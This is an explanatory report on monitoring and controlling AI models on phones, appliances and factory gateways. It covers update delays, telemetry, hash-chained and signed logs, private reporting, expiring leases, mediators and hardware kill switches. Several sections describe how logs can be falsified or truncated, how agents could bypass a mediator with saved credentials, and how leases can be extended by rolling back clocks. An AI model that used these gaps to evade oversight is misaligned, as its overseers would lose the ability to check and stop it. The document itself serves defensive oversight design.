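Control of the update channel makes quick fixes possible but doesn't guarantee them. Google maintains Android's shared kernel and also makes the Pixel, so it controlled nearly the whole update route, yet fixes for exploitable flaws on the Pixel still took about six months. Someone also has to decide that a fix is urgent. A fix for a model that sometimes misreads drug doses might wait for the next scheduled release unless the maker treats the error as seriously as a security flaw.

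Phones that can't run the newest model are another exception. Even with automatic updates on, they may receive no model updates unless the maker also keeps correcting the older model. To an outside observer, this would look the same as the end of support.

### The case for expecting the same again

Models inside appliances and apps are more likely to repeat the slow patching seen in IoT devices, because the model is often a third-party component. Suppose a doorbell maker compresses an open model and uses it to describe visitors. A year later, the model's developer releases a version that makes fewer mistakes about faces. The doorbell maker has to notice the release, compress it, test it on the doorbell's chip and put it into new firmware. *AutoFirm* found delays of more than two years in getting new library versions into firmware, even though libraries are much smaller and easier to replace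 than models.

A library's maintainers can often repair one fault and leave everything else alone, but a developer of open models may instead publish a newer model that behaves differently in many ways. A doorbell maker has little reason to repeat all its tests with the newer model for a product it no longer sells.

An app store can install a new version of an app automatically, but only if the developer releases one. Many of the government apps that MacDonald and Herwig examined had gone years without an update. A model shipped inside such an app would be equally old, even if the phone's owner installed every update.

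None of the studies here covered cars, so the IoT figures are a poor basis for predicting how well carmakers would patch a driving model. Cars stay in use much longer than phones, so the end of support matters more. But a carmaker can identify its customers and update a car when it comes in for service, and it has more to lose from a dangerous fault than the maker of a cheap camera.

The concentration of manufacturing is a little more encouraging. Kumar and colleagues found more than 14,000 manufacturers, but 100 of them had made 90% of the devices. If edge AI is similarly concentrated, better practice at fairly few companies would reach most devices. The remaining 10% would still amount to millions of devices, made by companies that few regulators or researchers have heard of.

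### What anyone has measured about models themselves

These studies don't show how many phones, apps or vehicles run an outdated AI model. The Ollama scans come closest, but they recorded the version of the program that runs the model, and updating that program doesn't change the model's weights.

Xu and colleagues listed the models that owners had installed. Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and the original Llama 3 were all among the ten most common, so many owners kept a model after its developer had released a successor. This doesn't show that they missed a fix, because an owner may prefer the older model or keep several on one machine. A label such as "llama3:latest" also doesn't show when the owner downloaded the file.

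Outsiders can't easily survey phones the way Ebbers surveyed routers, because a phone doesn't show its model's version on an open web page. Apple and Google are much better placed to count, and could publish the share of devices on each version of their built-in models.

Such a share could improve even if few devices were updated. For one Ollama vulnerability, the share of hosts running a vulnerable version fell from 55.32% to 23.65% in seven months, but hardly any owners had upgraded. The share fell mainly because old hosts disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. In the same way, a phone maker's figures could improve because people bought new phones, while the old phones stayed in use with the old model. To distinguish updates from new purchases, the operator has to track individual devices, or groups of devices sold in the same month if privacy rules out tracking each one.

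The operator of a managed fleet can also distinguish causes of delay that outside researchers cannot. It can record when a fix was ready, when it offered the fix to each gateway, when the gateway downloaded it and when valid evidence showed the new model running. If 200 gateways downloaded the file but never started the new model, the operator should look for an installation fault. If the gateways never requested the file, the operator should check whether they are still connected.

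## Recording what the model does

Good update records show a factory operator which gateways run the newest model, but not what the model did. If the maintenance assistant ordered forty pumps overnight, the operator needs to find out what prompted the order and who approved it. Software on the device has to record this information, store it and send some of it to the operator.

### What to record

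The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises security teams to define a fixed set of telemetry with five parts:

- device posture, meaning the device's general security condition
- hashes of the firmware and the model
- attestation results
- sensor health
- inference statistics

Only the inference statistics describe the model's behaviour. They include the number of inferences, the model's confidence and the time taken. The Centre also recommends logging the actions an AI system takes on its own and when a person intervenes, so that the organisation can study near misses as well as accidents.

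Simple statistics can be useful. Nordic Semiconductor's *Model lifecycle and observability* describes a software library for small wireless chips that tracks how often a model predicts each category, how confident it is and how often its prediction switches. The device periodically uploads a summary. On a device that listens for spoken commands, a slow fall in confidence over several months may mean that the model no longer suits its surroundings or that the microphone is wearing out. A sudden change just after an update is more likely to come from a bug in the code that prepares the sound for the model.

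The library calculates these statistics from the model's raw output, so it can miss a mistake in the code that acts on that output. On the hospital's X-ray unit, for example, statistics about the model's scores would look normal after someone raised the alert threshold, so the hospital also has to count the alerts.

Chung and Badhe propose a short event record to track where an assistant sends information, which statistics don't show. The record leaves out messages, screenshots and anything the assistant has inferred about the user.

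| Group | What the record contains | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Feature, region, policy version, type of task, test used | To compare similar devices |
| Release | Build number | To compare behaviour before and after an update |
| Event | Event number and type, a code for the recipient, a reference to supporting files | To match each transfer of data with the notice the user received |
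| Coverage | Observed, missing or not collected | To avoid counting a missing report as a safe one |

The recipient code is a hash computed with a secret key. Each recipient keeps the same code throughout one comparison period, so an analyst could notice that an assistant had started sending data to someone new after an update, without learning who it was. The key changes after each period so that the analyst cannot follow a recipient into the next one. Anyone who holds the key can still test a guess about who a recipient is by computing the code for a suspected address.

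Chung and Badhe would also hide results for groups of devices so small that the other fields might identify someone. They haven't collected any events from devices, so nobody knows how many problems the record would reveal.

### An entry for one email

Investigating a single action requires more detail than a fleet record provides. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The entry below follows that paper's format, with an entry number and a model hash added for an agent that runs on a laptop.

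| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 1042 |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 10:02:14 UTC |
| Agent | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 |
| Model hash | 7c1e…b4 |
| Acting for | alvarez |
| Tool | send_email |
| Recipient | counsel@example.org |
| Attachment | File with hash 9f2c…e1 |
| Approval | Grant g-5531, from the firm's authorization server |
| Reference | tx-19, for matching this entry with other systems' records |

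The grant is a permission that a signed-in person approved before the agent sent the email. The firm's authorization server keeps its own record of the grant, so an investigator can verify the approval without relying on the agent. For another email in the same case, the agent's log shows only that the user confirmed the action in the chat window, and the server has no matching grant. The firm's policy required a grant, so sending that email broke the policy even though the log appears to show approval.

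Standards for these entries are still in draft. Yue Zhao and colleagues point out that an IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record that an agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

An operator might also want to log the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes such a log less valuable.

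### Chaining the entries together

If the log is an ordinary file, anyone who controls the laptop can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by combining each entry with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

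Suppose the agent on the laptop records four actions:

1. It reads the user's calendar.
2. It emails a contract to a competitor.
3. It summarises a report.
4. It deletes a file.

After the third action, the laptop sends h₃ to the operator. It then loses its connection and records the fourth action offline.

An intruder now edits the second entry so that the contract appears to have gone to the firm's own lawyer. That changes h₂, and also h₃, because h₃ depends on h₂. The intruder can recalculate every hash on the laptop so that the altered log looks consistent. But the operator still has the original h₃, which no longer matches the one on the laptop. The operator can tell that someone changed at least one of the first three entries, but not which one or what it originally contained.

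If the intruder deletes the fourth entry instead, the three remaining entries still produce h₃, so the log passes the check and the operator has no evidence that a fourth entry existed. The operator would have noticed that the log was too short if the laptop had sent h₄ before the deletion. If the laptop had sent no hashes, the intruder could have rewritten all four entries undetected.

How often the device sends its latest hash matters a great deal. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, so a connected device can send one after every entry.

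Tests of hash-chained logs can look more reassuring than they should. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which researchers tampered with ten-entry logs 500 times and the check caught every attempt. The five tampering methods included changing a middle entry and swapping the first two, but none removed the final entries. The attacker also lacked the secret key needed to compute the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chained log of agents' tool use, acknowledges that someone with full access could rewrite the whole log. Only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the change.

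The method is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later found a way to protect the entries a computer wrote before an intruder took control of it. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, which makes large logs quicker to check. Confirming that a tree of a million entries contains a given one takes about 20 hashes.

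### Signing entries and storing them offline

A hash chain doesn't show which device produced the log, so the device can sign its latest hash with a key in protected hardware. Another computer then can't submit a false log in the device's name unless the key leaks. Malware that controls the device's operating system can still use the hardware to sign a false entry.

For devices with poor connections, the Canadian Centre recommends signing the logs, storing them and forwarding them when the connection returns. Text logs rarely take up too much space. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each entry is 500 bytes, the log grows by 1 MB a day. The bigger problem is that the operator can't check anything the device has recorded since its last report, and an owner with something to hide can keep the device offline indefinitely.

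*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, April 2026) describes a design that combines signing and offline storage on Android phones. It is meant to help publishers that license articles to AI companies find out how agents use those articles. After an agent on a phone reads a licensed article, the phone creates a receipt with the time, a hash of the article and the licence terms. The receipt also records the phone's patch level and whether the signing key is in StrongBox, the separate security chip. The phone signs the receipt with that key.

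While the phone is offline, it stores its receipts in an encrypted database, and it later sends them in batches of up to 100. A central server, the broker, checks the phone's certificates, rejects phones with unlocked bootloaders and discards duplicate receipts. It also rejects any receipt more than seven days old, so a phone that had been offline for ten days would lose the receipts from its first three days offline.

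The broker also compares the article's hash with the one the publisher reported. A match is stronger evidence than the phone's signature alone, because the publisher wrote its record separately. But many of an agent's actions, such as deleting a file from the phone, leave no record outside the phone to compare.

Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can leave events out, and that attesting the key doesn't show whether the app is genuine. They haven't measured the system's performance yet, so their figure of under 100 milliseconds for a StrongBox signature is a target. Receipts that the broker has already accepted stay valid even if Google later revokes the phone's key.

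### When an intact log is false

A chained and signed log shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them, but not that they were true to begin with. An intruder who controls the recording software can leave out the email to the competitor, and the resulting log will pass every check described so far.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) tested this with Aider, a coding assistant. They added a hash chain to its log and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

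Records can also be incomplete without anybody tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this or a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, though each record looked complete.

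Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to tell the altered records from genuine ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the genuine ones. A panel of people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

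What did work was a second record. The researchers kept their own log of the messages between the agent software and the model, outside the software's control, and compared the two. In their strictest test, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. They also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. (That audit relied on a language model to read the source code, though a second company's model reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16 and gave the last one only partial credit.)

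The results are persuasive, but a second record is harder to keep on a phone. Dai and colleagues controlled the computers that ran the agents, and they could check their log against the model provider's stored copy of every call. A model that runs on a phone has no such provider. Of the systems described earlier, the FlexServe prototype comes closest to keeping a second record there, because it signs a proof of each answer inside protected hardware. The proof covers what the model received and wrote, but not what the agent's tools then did.

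For many actions, the best second record is in the system that the action affects. A mail server logs the emails that pass through it, and the pump supplier has a record of the factory's order. In the invented case of the firm's email agent, the signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm needs more evidence to tell which of these happened.

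Developers of these logs often acknowledge the limitation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal". The log protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event will. A buyer told that a product has tamper-proof logs should ask which of the agent's actions another system also records.

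### Counting without learning who

Sometimes an operator only needs to know how common something is. A phone maker might want to know the share of its phones on which the assistant refused a request as dangerous this month. Some users wouldn't want the maker to know whether their phone was one of them, even if the request was innocent.

Randomised response lets the maker estimate the share of phones whose true answer is "yes" without being sure of any one phone's answer. Each phone flips a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

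Let p be the true share of phones with a refusal and λ the share that report "yes". Half the phones tell the truth and contribute p/2 to λ. The other half answer at random and contribute 1/4. So λ = p/2 + 1/4, which rearranges to

p = 2λ − 1/2

If the true rate is 2%, about 26% of phones report "yes", and the formula turns 26% back into 2%. A "yes" from a particular phone is weak evidence that it had a refusal, because only about 6% of the phones that report "yes" really had one.

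The random answers also make the estimate less precise. With n phones, its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is 2√(λ(1 − λ)/n). At a true rate of 2%, this gives:

| Devices | Standard error, in percentage points | Range for 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | −1.8% to 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | −3.4% to 7.4% |

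With randomised response, a company with a million phones could detect a rise in the rate from 2% to 3%, but a company with a thousand could not distinguish 2% from zero, and its estimate might be negative. If every phone reported its true value, a thousand phones would give a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. Randomised response would need about 39,000 phones to match that.

The protection also weakens if a phone flips new coins every time the maker asks the same question. Over 30 days, a phone whose true answer is always "yes" would report "yes" about 22 times, and one whose true answer is always "no" would report it about 8 times, so the maker could tell them apart. To prevent this, the phone can keep giving its first answer or limit how often it replies.

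Randomised response also works only if the phone can determine the true answer. A phone can count refusals, but it usually can't detect that its model has misread a drug dose.

### How Google collects reports

Google uses a different kind of private reporting, which adds random noise to the total instead of to each phone's answer. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it works in Recorder, a Pixel app that transcribes and summarises speech. If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone encrypts some transcripts and sends them to Google's servers. There, a language model inside a trusted execution environment sorts them into topics, such as reminders or business meetings. The system counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise and releases only the totals to Google's staff.

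A number called ε (epsilon) describes how much privacy the noise provides. One user's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Google published an example with ε = 1, which makes the factor about 2.7. In the coin-flipping method, a phone whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to report "yes" as one whose true answer is "no", so the two guarantees are similarly strong.

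Adding the noise only once makes the result much more precise. For a simple count at ε = 1, the usual method adds noise of about 1.4 devices, however large the fleet is. With a thousand phones, that is an error of 0.14 percentage points, on top of ordinary sampling uncertainty, so the count could be informative even for a small fleet.

In exchange, the transcripts have to leave the phone, and the user has to trust the hardware that processes them. The servers use AMD's protected virtual machines, which the TEE.fail attack affected. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that their guarantee is subject to known weaknesses in such hardware.

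A newer Google system relies less on protected hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that phones encrypt their reports so that a server can add them up without decrypting any single one. Only the total, with noise added, becomes readable. If someone broke into the protected hardware, the individual reports would still be encrypted. Each phone sends a single message, whereas earlier versions required phones to stay online for several rounds.

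Google announced this system in May 2026 for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content on the phone. Gascón and Raykova point out that knowing a model is running doesn't show how well it works. A translation model may translate new slang from one region poorly, or an image classifier may be less accurate in certain light. The SafetyCore team wants to know how often the service's detections are right without seeing the content that triggered them.

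### Half a billion phones, one second each

The largest published example of telemetry from phones didn't use noise. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, January 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested the cryptographic functions that Android phones use to protect keys. Google added the test to its Play Integrity service and ran it on a random sample of devices between 5 March and 6 May 2024, for at most a second each time. The researchers collected 1.5 trillion samples from roughly 600 million devices.

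Patterns across chips and phone models revealed faults that would be hard to find on a few laboratory phones. The chipmaker Unisoc confirmed a vulnerability in its latest protected environments, which had produced signatures containing zeros in place of random values. Google confirmed that some weak keys came from a flaw it had already fixed. MediaTek said the problems on its chips came from protected environments built by other companies. These results also matter for monitoring because a signed log depends on the same functions.

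The study also found that 8.7% of phones with the most memory supported StrongBox, as did 0.2% of the cheapest phones. *KeyDroid* cites a much higher estimate of 45%. The figures may cover different chips, but an operator that required StrongBox signatures for its logs could exclude most of its users.

DroidCCT did not need to add noise because it collected nothing that users had written or said. The phones ran the tests on random or fixed inputs, and the researchers kept only coarse details about each device, such as its model and chip. An operator could test an AI model similarly by having each device run a few standard prompts and report the results. This would reveal whether the model malfunctions on one type of chip, but not how it responds to real users.

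To avoid identifying users, the researchers discarded data from any device model with fewer than 100 samples. This was a weaker protection than it sounds, because a single phone could produce hundreds of samples in its one second of sampling. A rare model with only one phone in the study could therefore still meet the minimum. This would do little harm here, since the samples contained no personal content, but reports about what people ask an assistant should require a minimum number of people instead of samples.

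### A trend or an incident

Suppose a patient complains that a phone assistant misread the dose in a hospital letter. Counts from the whole fleet could show whether such complaints rose after the last update, but not what the assistant told this patient, because noise is added to the counts to keep the operator from learning about any individual. A full log of every conversation would settle the complaint, but it would also give the operator access to everyone else's hospital letters.

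One compromise is to keep the detailed log on the phone and send the operator only its hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its log by default and lets someone disclose a single event. The patient could release the entry about the letter, and the operator could check it against the hash it already had. This works well when the user wants the operator to see what happened. But a user who has misused the assistant can refuse to release the log or destroy it, and the operator can't recover its contents from the hashes.

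Keeping a detailed log on the phone also creates a record that someone could steal. An abusive partner or a repairer could read months of the assistant's activity in one place. Chung and Badhe therefore treat logs as private data and say the operator should keep them small, restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule. The law may also require some operators to keep logs for a minimum time.

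Deleting old entries would normally break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by chaining hashes of the contents instead of the contents themselves. It can then erase the contents of an old entry and still show that the entry existed and what decision it recorded.

The conflict is milder in a managed fleet, because the operator owns the devices and usually has a good reason to see what they do. A factory can log every order that its maintenance assistant places, but the same log shows which technician asked for help, how often and at what hour. Such a log can be revealing even if it omits the content of each request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) warn in *AI Identity* that a record of when agents proved their identity, and to whom, is a "detailed behavioral map" of an organisation's agents. If each agent works for one person, the record also maps what that person does all day. The factory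 could reduce this exposure by encrypting the technician's name in each entry and decrypting it only when someone disputes an order.

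## Acting on a failed check, an old version or a silent device

When a device fails attestation, runs an old version or stops reporting, the operator has to decide what to do. A failed check may mean tampering, or only that the operator's list of reference values is out of date. An old version usually means that an update hasn't arrived. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because the device may be in a drawer or a tunnel, or its owner may have disconnected it on purpose.

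### From a second check to a full stop

The mildest response to a failed check is to ask for fresh evidence. Many phones report their state at start-up, so the owner may have to restart the phone first. For an old version, the mildest response is to offer the update again and set a deadline.

If the doubt remains, the operator can limit what the model may do. A factory's maintenance assistant could keep answering questions about manuals but lose the ability to order parts. The operator can also withhold keys and credentials, so the device receives no new weights and can't log in to other systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends using short-lived credentials and, where the stakes are higher, issuing them only to devices in a trusted state.

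Quarantine cuts the device off from the rest of the network, and the strongest response is to stop the model. The Canadian Centre also recommends remotely wiping a lost or stolen device, but wiping one that is only under suspicion would destroy the evidence of what happened to it.

Many of these responses depend on a connection that a suspicious device may not have.

| Response | Does it work offline? |
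|---|---|
| Ask for fresh evidence | No |
| Limit tools or data | Yes, if software on the device already has the rule |
| Withhold keys and credentials | The device gets no new ones, but those it already holds work until they expire |
| Quarantine | Equipment on the same site can do it without the internet, but the local model keeps running |
| Stop the model | Only through a switch on the device or a permission that expires |

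Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's phones and computers, lets administrators schedule such steps. By default, Intune marks a device noncompliant as soon as it detects a failure, and another Microsoft service can then block the device's access, according to Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune*. Administrators can instead give the user a grace period. A grace period suits a late update better than a swapped model, which could do harm in the meantime.

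### Keys that expire

A "stop" command can't reliably shut down a device whose owner wants it to keep running, because the owner can block the command from reaching it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it.

Microsoft recommends treating the release of a key as a renewable lease, because a device's state can change after the operator has approved it. The device sends evidence of its state, and the verifier releases the key that decrypts the weights. The device has to send fresh evidence before the lease ends. If that evidence no longer matches the approved state, the verifier doesn't renew the lease, and the device can no longer use the key.

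A shorter lease stops revoked devices sooner but locks out more devices that are only offline. In a hypothetical fleet of one million devices that renew their leases daily when connected, 2% might have been offline for over a week. A seven-day lease would lock out those 20,000 devices, though most may have nothing wrong with them. With a 30-day lease, any that reconnected within 30 days of their last renewal would keep working, but a device that renewed just before the operator revoked its approval could run for up to another 30 days.

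Intune handles silent devices similarly. It treats a device as noncompliant if the device doesn't report within a set period, according to a member of Microsoft's external staff replying to Sharma (2023) in *How is Active non compliance state works in Intune*. The period is 30 days by default, and administrators can set it to anything from 1 to 120 days, according to *How to Manage Intune Compliance Policy Settings*. The consequences are milder than those of a lease on the model, since a laptop that loses access to company email can still be used for other things.

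An operator can ease the compromise with two deadlines. After seven days without renewal, each of the 20,000 devices could lose the ability to send email or spend money, and after 30 days it could lose the model. A user on a long expedition could still ask questions for most of the month, while a stolen device would lose its most dangerous abilities within a week.

A lease can also limit how long a device runs an old version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the paper by Petrie and colleagues, suggests that each licence name the lowest version allowed to run. A device could then ignore an update only until it needed its next licence. The licence can arrive by any route, so a technician could carry it to a machine that is never online.

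Microsoft already sells AI software for such machines, including programs that transcribe speech and translate text. The software records its usage on the customer's own storage. According to Microsoft's documentation, a licence file serves as the key that decrypts parts of the software, and customers pay for a calendar year at a time. An operator that relied only on a year-long licence to stop a model could wait up to a year for it to stop.

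Leases have technical weaknesses too. An owner who can set back the device's clock can extend the lease. *Technical Options* proposes a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles, but with a counter, an owner could save up cycles for later by leaving the chip idle. A lease also can't stop someone from using decrypted weights they copied while it was valid.

In the hypothetical fleet with seven-day leases, a renewal server failure lasting longer than a week would lock out all one million devices. An intruder who controlled the server could also lock them out deliberately.

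### One real alarm in six

Even a check with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if few devices have a problem. Suppose 0.1% of ten million devices have been tampered with, and a check catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

| | Tampered with | Untouched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Alarms | 9,900 | 49,950 | 59,850 |
| No alarm | 100 | 9,940,050 | 9,940,150 |

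The probability that an alarm is real is

9,900 / (9,900 + 49,950) ≈ 0.165

or about one in six. If the operator automatically shut down every flagged device, it would stop about five untouched devices for each one that someone had tampered with. It would also miss 100 tampered devices.

Shutting down a device is worthwhile on average only if a tampered device would do more than about five times the harm of stopping an untouched one, assuming the shutdown prevents all of the tampered device's harm. A stolen device that can unlock a bank vault might meet that standard, but a writing assistant with an altered system prompt probably wouldn't.

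Investigating 59,850 alarms by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 10,000 hours, which is more than five years of work for one person. The operator of 2,000 factory gateways would have the same proportion of false alarms but only about 12 alarms in total, so a technician could investigate them all. Operators of large consumer fleets are therefore the most tempted to shut devices down automatically, but they would also stop the most devices belonging to innocent people.

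A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 9,801 of the real alarms and about 250 of the false ones, so nearly 98% of the remaining alarms would be real. But repeating the same check rarely gives independent results. A phone that fails because its owner installed another operating system will fail again an hour later. If half of the 49,950 untouched devices also failed the second check, only 28% of the remaining alarms would be real. The second check should use different evidence, such as the device's network traffic or a record kept by a system that the model used.

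Checking more often can wrongly flag more devices. If the errors were independent from day to day, a daily check would wrongly flag about 14% of untouched devices, or 1.4 million, at least once in 30 days.

The Canadian Centre wants serious events, such as a failed integrity check, to trigger immediate action, and less serious ones to go to a person for review. Immediate action can be as mild as suspending the device's most dangerous permissions and leaving the rest of it running while the operator gathers more evidence.

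The Centre also suggests that smaller organisations start with basic rules that automatically quarantine a device, for example after a spike in processor use or a connection to a new destination. Those rules need adjusting for AI, because processor use on a device that runs a language model may spike whenever somebody asks it a question.

The operator should also look at how alarms cluster before acting on them. If thousands of devices of one type fail within an hour of an update, the operator has probably published the wrong reference value. An automatic shutdown would turn that clerical error into an outage, so it would be sensible to limit how many devices the system can stop in a day without a person's approval.

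### When stopping the model is dangerous

Stopping the model that steers a car on a motorway could kill someone, whereas stopping a writing assistant only delays the user. In a physical system, the response to a failed check therefore has to include a safe state for the machine and a way to reach it.

The Canadian Centre advises organisations to find every point where AI affects physical equipment, work out the worst outcome if the AI fails, and confirm that there is a safe fallback that works without the AI. If there isn't one, it recommends adding independent hardware, such as an emergency stop or a spring-return valve. A motor holds a spring-return valve in its working position, and a spring moves it to the safe position if the power fails. The engineer has to decide which position is safe. A fuel valve should usually spring shut, while a valve that supplies cooling water may need to spring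 open.

Independent hardware also protects against changes that monitoring has not detected. If someone raised a safety alarm's trigger from 150 pounds per square inch to 500, as in the Centre's example, a mechanical relief valve set to open slightly above 150 would still release the pressure. Engineers call a device that physically prevents a dangerous state an interlock.

People also need a way to take over, and the Canadian Centre wants it to work independently of the AI. A stop button on a delivery robot should therefore cut power to the motors directly. If it only sent a request to the robot's planning software, a fault in that software could keep the robot moving. The Centre also wants organisations to train staff to recognise unreliable output and take manual control, since an override is of little use to people who have never practised using it.

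Some actions have no mechanical safeguard such as a relief valve. For these, the operator can use a mediator, Microsoft's name for a program outside the model that approves or blocks the model's actions. Microsoft says a model's output should recommend actions, not authorise them, so the mediator releases the credentials for an action only after approving it.

A limit on frequency catches problems that a limit on each action would miss. If a maintenance assistant ordered 40 pumps overnight in separate orders, each order could be below the price that requires a supervisor's approval. A mediator that allowed three orders a night would block the other 37.

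The mediator can run on the device, so these limits still apply when the operator's monitoring is down. The operator can also make them stricter in that case. For example, if the gateway hasn't reached the log server for an hour, the mediator could let the assistant read manuals but not place orders. This gives an owner or intruder less to gain from cutting the connection or creating gaps in the log.

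A mediator works only if the model has no other route to the same system. If the assistant can run arbitrary code and finds a saved password for the supplier's website, it can order pumps without going through the mediator. Microsoft therefore wants operators to protect and attest both the mediator and its credentials. An approved action can still be harmful, so Microsoft calls for independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour when an action is irreversible or has serious consequences.

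### Rules that expire inside the chip

All of these responses are easier to enforce if the hardware won't run without permission. The most detailed public proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues published in three parts in June 2025. It concerns the specialised chips in AI data centres, and governments would use it mainly to verify or enforce international agreements.

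Under the proposal, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can report how someone is using the chip. Its designers can also have it enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Opening the enclosure wipes the chip's secret keys.

The rules would expire, so the guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or else block the chip from operating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another of the three parts, suggests starting with a lifetime of about one month, so that developers can fix early bugs quickly, and lengthening it as the firmware becomes more stable. An owner who dislikes a new rule could ignore a voluntary update, but with expiry the chip would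 eventually stop working.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. If a chip needs a licence for all its work, the issuer can shut it down remotely, and could do this to a political opponent as easily as to a terrorist.

Petrie and colleagues suggest several limits on that power. All of a small group of major states would have to sign any new rules, so no single state could impose them. A majority could extend the existing rules, so no single state could shut everything down by refusing to sign. The chip could also fall back to a baseline that nobody can revoke, which they compare to a "bill of rights". This baseline might always allow small groups of chips to run anything, or allow any chip to run models that the authorities have already approved.

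However, the baseline weakens enforcement. *Technical Options* acknowledges that nobody can reliably fix a security flaw in a baseline that can't be revoked. A generous baseline leaves dangerous uses possible, and a very restrictive one is nearly the same as an off switch.

The proposal also allows for chips that only verify. They would report what they had done but block nothing, and people would decide on the consequences. This would give governments less new power over owners, but it couldn't stop someone who has smuggled a chip out of reach and doesn't care about sanctions.

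FlexHEG is a research proposal, and Petrie and colleagues think a secure version could take several years to develop. They base the proposal on the assumption that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology. *International Security Applications* says enforcement belongs only on specialised AI chips and not on "individuals' personal communication devices". An operator that wanted to put expiring rules in phones could use the mechanism, but it couldn't cite the proposal as support for doing so.

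### The dispute over remote shutdown

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that such a scheme would cover, rejects any hardware shutdown. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, calls a kill switch a single point of failure and "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA accepts remote wiping on smartphones because the software is optional and the user controls it.

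The company also had commercial reasons to object. It published the statement after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking in its H20 chips and while US policymakers were considering tracking requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Its warning about a single point of failure is still sound, as the example of the failed renewal server shows. Its warning about secret backdoors applies less well to flexHEG, whose design would be open for anyone to inspect.

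Accounts differ on whether tracking is technically possible. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that tracking is feasible. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would also count, so the bill may not lead to tracking in the chip at all.

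Another US bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, and would let the government order them to do so after a serious incident. The government would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, including slowing the model, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, introduced the bill on 23 July and in late November wanted it passed before the new Congress takes over, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

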